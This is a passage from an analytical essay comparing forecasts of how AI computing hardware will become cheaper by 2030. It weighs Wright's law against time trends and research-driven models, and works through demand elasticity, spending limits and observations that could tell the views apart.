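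The forecast underestimated the improvement in 2025. It projected that the full cost of owning one H100's worth of computing power would fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025, a 1.6-fold improvement, whereas Epoch AI found a 1.9-fold improvement for chips alone. Its assumption about demand has been more accurate so far. A shortage raised GPU rental prices in 2026, a year earlier than forecast.

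AI 2027 forecasts chip production separately from price, so making more chips doesn't make them cheaper in its model. Packaging and memory are the main limits on output until 2027, after which a shortage of wafers could slow growth in output from 1.65-fold a year to 1.25-fold.

Later forecasts project slower growth in supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a separate scenario about Europe, draws on AI 2027's work and on forthcoming revisions by the same group. It projects that growth in AI computing will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because ASML can't make enough EUV machines. These figures measure computing by the electricity it uses, so computing power would grow faster as chips become more efficient.

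The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also now expects full automation of programming about three to five years later than its earlier model predicted. A large part of the change in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from expecting AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Later dates for advanced AI don't necessarily imply more expensive chips.

Cotra and AI 2027 thus rely mainly on a time trend, while Davidson and GATE rely mainly on research. None bases its hardware prices on Wright's law. GATE even includes an opposing effect, in which expanding the stock of chips faster makes each unit of computing more expensive. With illustrative values for its cost formula (an exponent of 2.5 and an adjustment time of one year), the price per unit is 1.9 times normal when a year's additions equal the world's existing computing power, and 2.9 times normal when they are twice that.

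Wright's law and this penalty can both hold, because shortages raise prices for a few years while experience lowers them over a longer period. But in a forecast that ends in 2030, shortages may affect prices more than experience does.

### Can demand for AI keep making chips cheaper?

People who credit production for cheaper computing can argue that AI has set off a loop in which demand for AI raises chip output, experience makes chips cheaper, and cheaper chips raise demand again. The loop can sustain itself only if each round is at least as big as the last.

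As in Nordhaus's model, this requires ε*b* to be at least 1, where ε is the elasticity of demand (how strongly purchases respond to price). At the 21% learning rate, the elasticity has to be at least 1/0.334, or about 3. If the true learning rate is 11%, as the wartime data suggest, it has to be at least about 6.

The elasticity for AI computing is unknown. If it were 1.8, the figure used for memory chips, the loop would need a learning rate of 32%, just above the 14% to 30% range calculated earlier for AI chips.

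Below the threshold, the loop adds to growth but gradually fades. Suppose that cumulative computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year in 2025 and that from then on, buyers purchase more only because prices fall. The gain in performance per dollar after *t* years is then

(1 + (1 − ε*b*)*qt*)^(*b*/(1 − ε*b*)),

where *q* is the starting growth rate, ln 3.3, or 1.19. The formula applies when ε*b* is below 1. At exactly 1, growth stays constant.

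| Elasticity | What buyers do | Growth in the first year | Growth in the fifth year | Gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buy the same amount of computing power every year | 30% | 6% | 1.9-fold |
| 1 | Spend the same amount of money every year | 34% | 9% | 2.2-fold |
| 1.8 | Spend somewhat more as prices fall | 39% | 14% | 2.8-fold |
| 3 | Spend much more as prices fall | 49% | 49% | 7.3-fold |

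If the elasticity is 1.8, production can keep growing 3.3-fold only if demand grows by 61% a year for reasons other than price. It may well have grown that fast in recent years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a cycle in which investment leads to better AI systems, which attract more users and more investment. But this cycle depends on AI becoming more useful, and it could continue for a while even if chips stopped getting cheaper. In 2026, demand for computing kept growing while rents rose.

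Better algorithms further complicate the loop because they reduce the computing needed for a given task, which lowers demand for chips unless people respond by using AI much more. Algorithms have also lowered the price of AI faster than hardware has, so growing use of AI is weak evidence of how buyers respond to chip prices.

Spending also limits the loop. If production grows 3.3-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending has to grow 2.2-fold a year. Spending on AI chips would then rise from $196 billion in 2025 to about $10 trillion in 2030, nearly a tenth of current world output, which GATE puts at around $110 trillion. If production grew 2.5-fold a year instead, spending would still reach about $4 trillion. Growth in production will therefore probably slow before 2030 unless AI greatly raises economic output.

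If spending stops growing, the row for an elasticity of 1 applies. Buyers still get more computing power each year because chips get cheaper, but growth in performance per dollar falls from 34% to 9% within five years and to about 5% in the tenth year. Someone who believes in a time trend would expect this growth rate to stay the same, as long as researchers keep their funding.

Production growth could slow even if companies have the money, because larger projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in an AI company's computing stock adds a year to the time from planning a project to completing it. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.9 years. An extra year makes that 2.9 years, or 2.2-fold growth a year. If the whole industry slowed down this much, the 21% learning rate would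 imply a 30% annual gain in performance per dollar.

### What could separate the views by 2030

The fastest projection, with a doubling time of 0.93 years, can be tested at the end of 2027, when performance per dollar should be 4.4 times its level at the end of 2025. If the best chips on sale by then offer only twice the 2025 level in the same number format, reaching the projected 42-fold gain by the end of 2030 will require a 21-fold rise in the remaining three years.

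The other views are harder to separate while sales keep growing quickly. A slowdown in sales with steady research spending would be a better test. If cumulative computing power grew by only 1.5-fold a year for two years, performance per dollar would rise 2.2-fold under the recent time trend, but 1.3-fold under Wright's law with a 21% learning rate.

Prices alone couldn't settle even that test. The two predictions differ by a factor of 1.7, and the recent rise in NVIDIA's gross margin could account for a difference at least that large. In a slump, NVIDIA might also cut its margin to keep customers, so performance per dollar could jump when Wright's law predicts slower progress. Production costs per unit of speed would be a better guide.

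A change in research spending would be less informative if GATE's assumptions are roughly right. Halving the budget would reduce the growth rate by only about 9%, which would be hard to detect in five years of uneven data. A large cut while sales were growing would still be worth watching, because Wright's law predicts that progress would continue.

A sign of succession would be a new kind of device that outside customers can buy, without a subsidy, for less per FLOP/s than the best GPU in the same number format. If GPU progress slows and no such device is on sale by 2030, believers in succession will have no basis for forecasting when progress will resume.

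The elasticity of demand may become easier to measure if the current shortage ends in a glut, because prices would then fall for reasons unrelated to improvements in AI, as flash prices did in 2023. If buyers bought 30% more computing power in response to a 10% drop in price, the feedback loop would look strong enough to sustain itself at the 21% learning rate. If they bought only 10% more, total spending would hardly change, and further growth in production would have to come from AI becoming more valuable.
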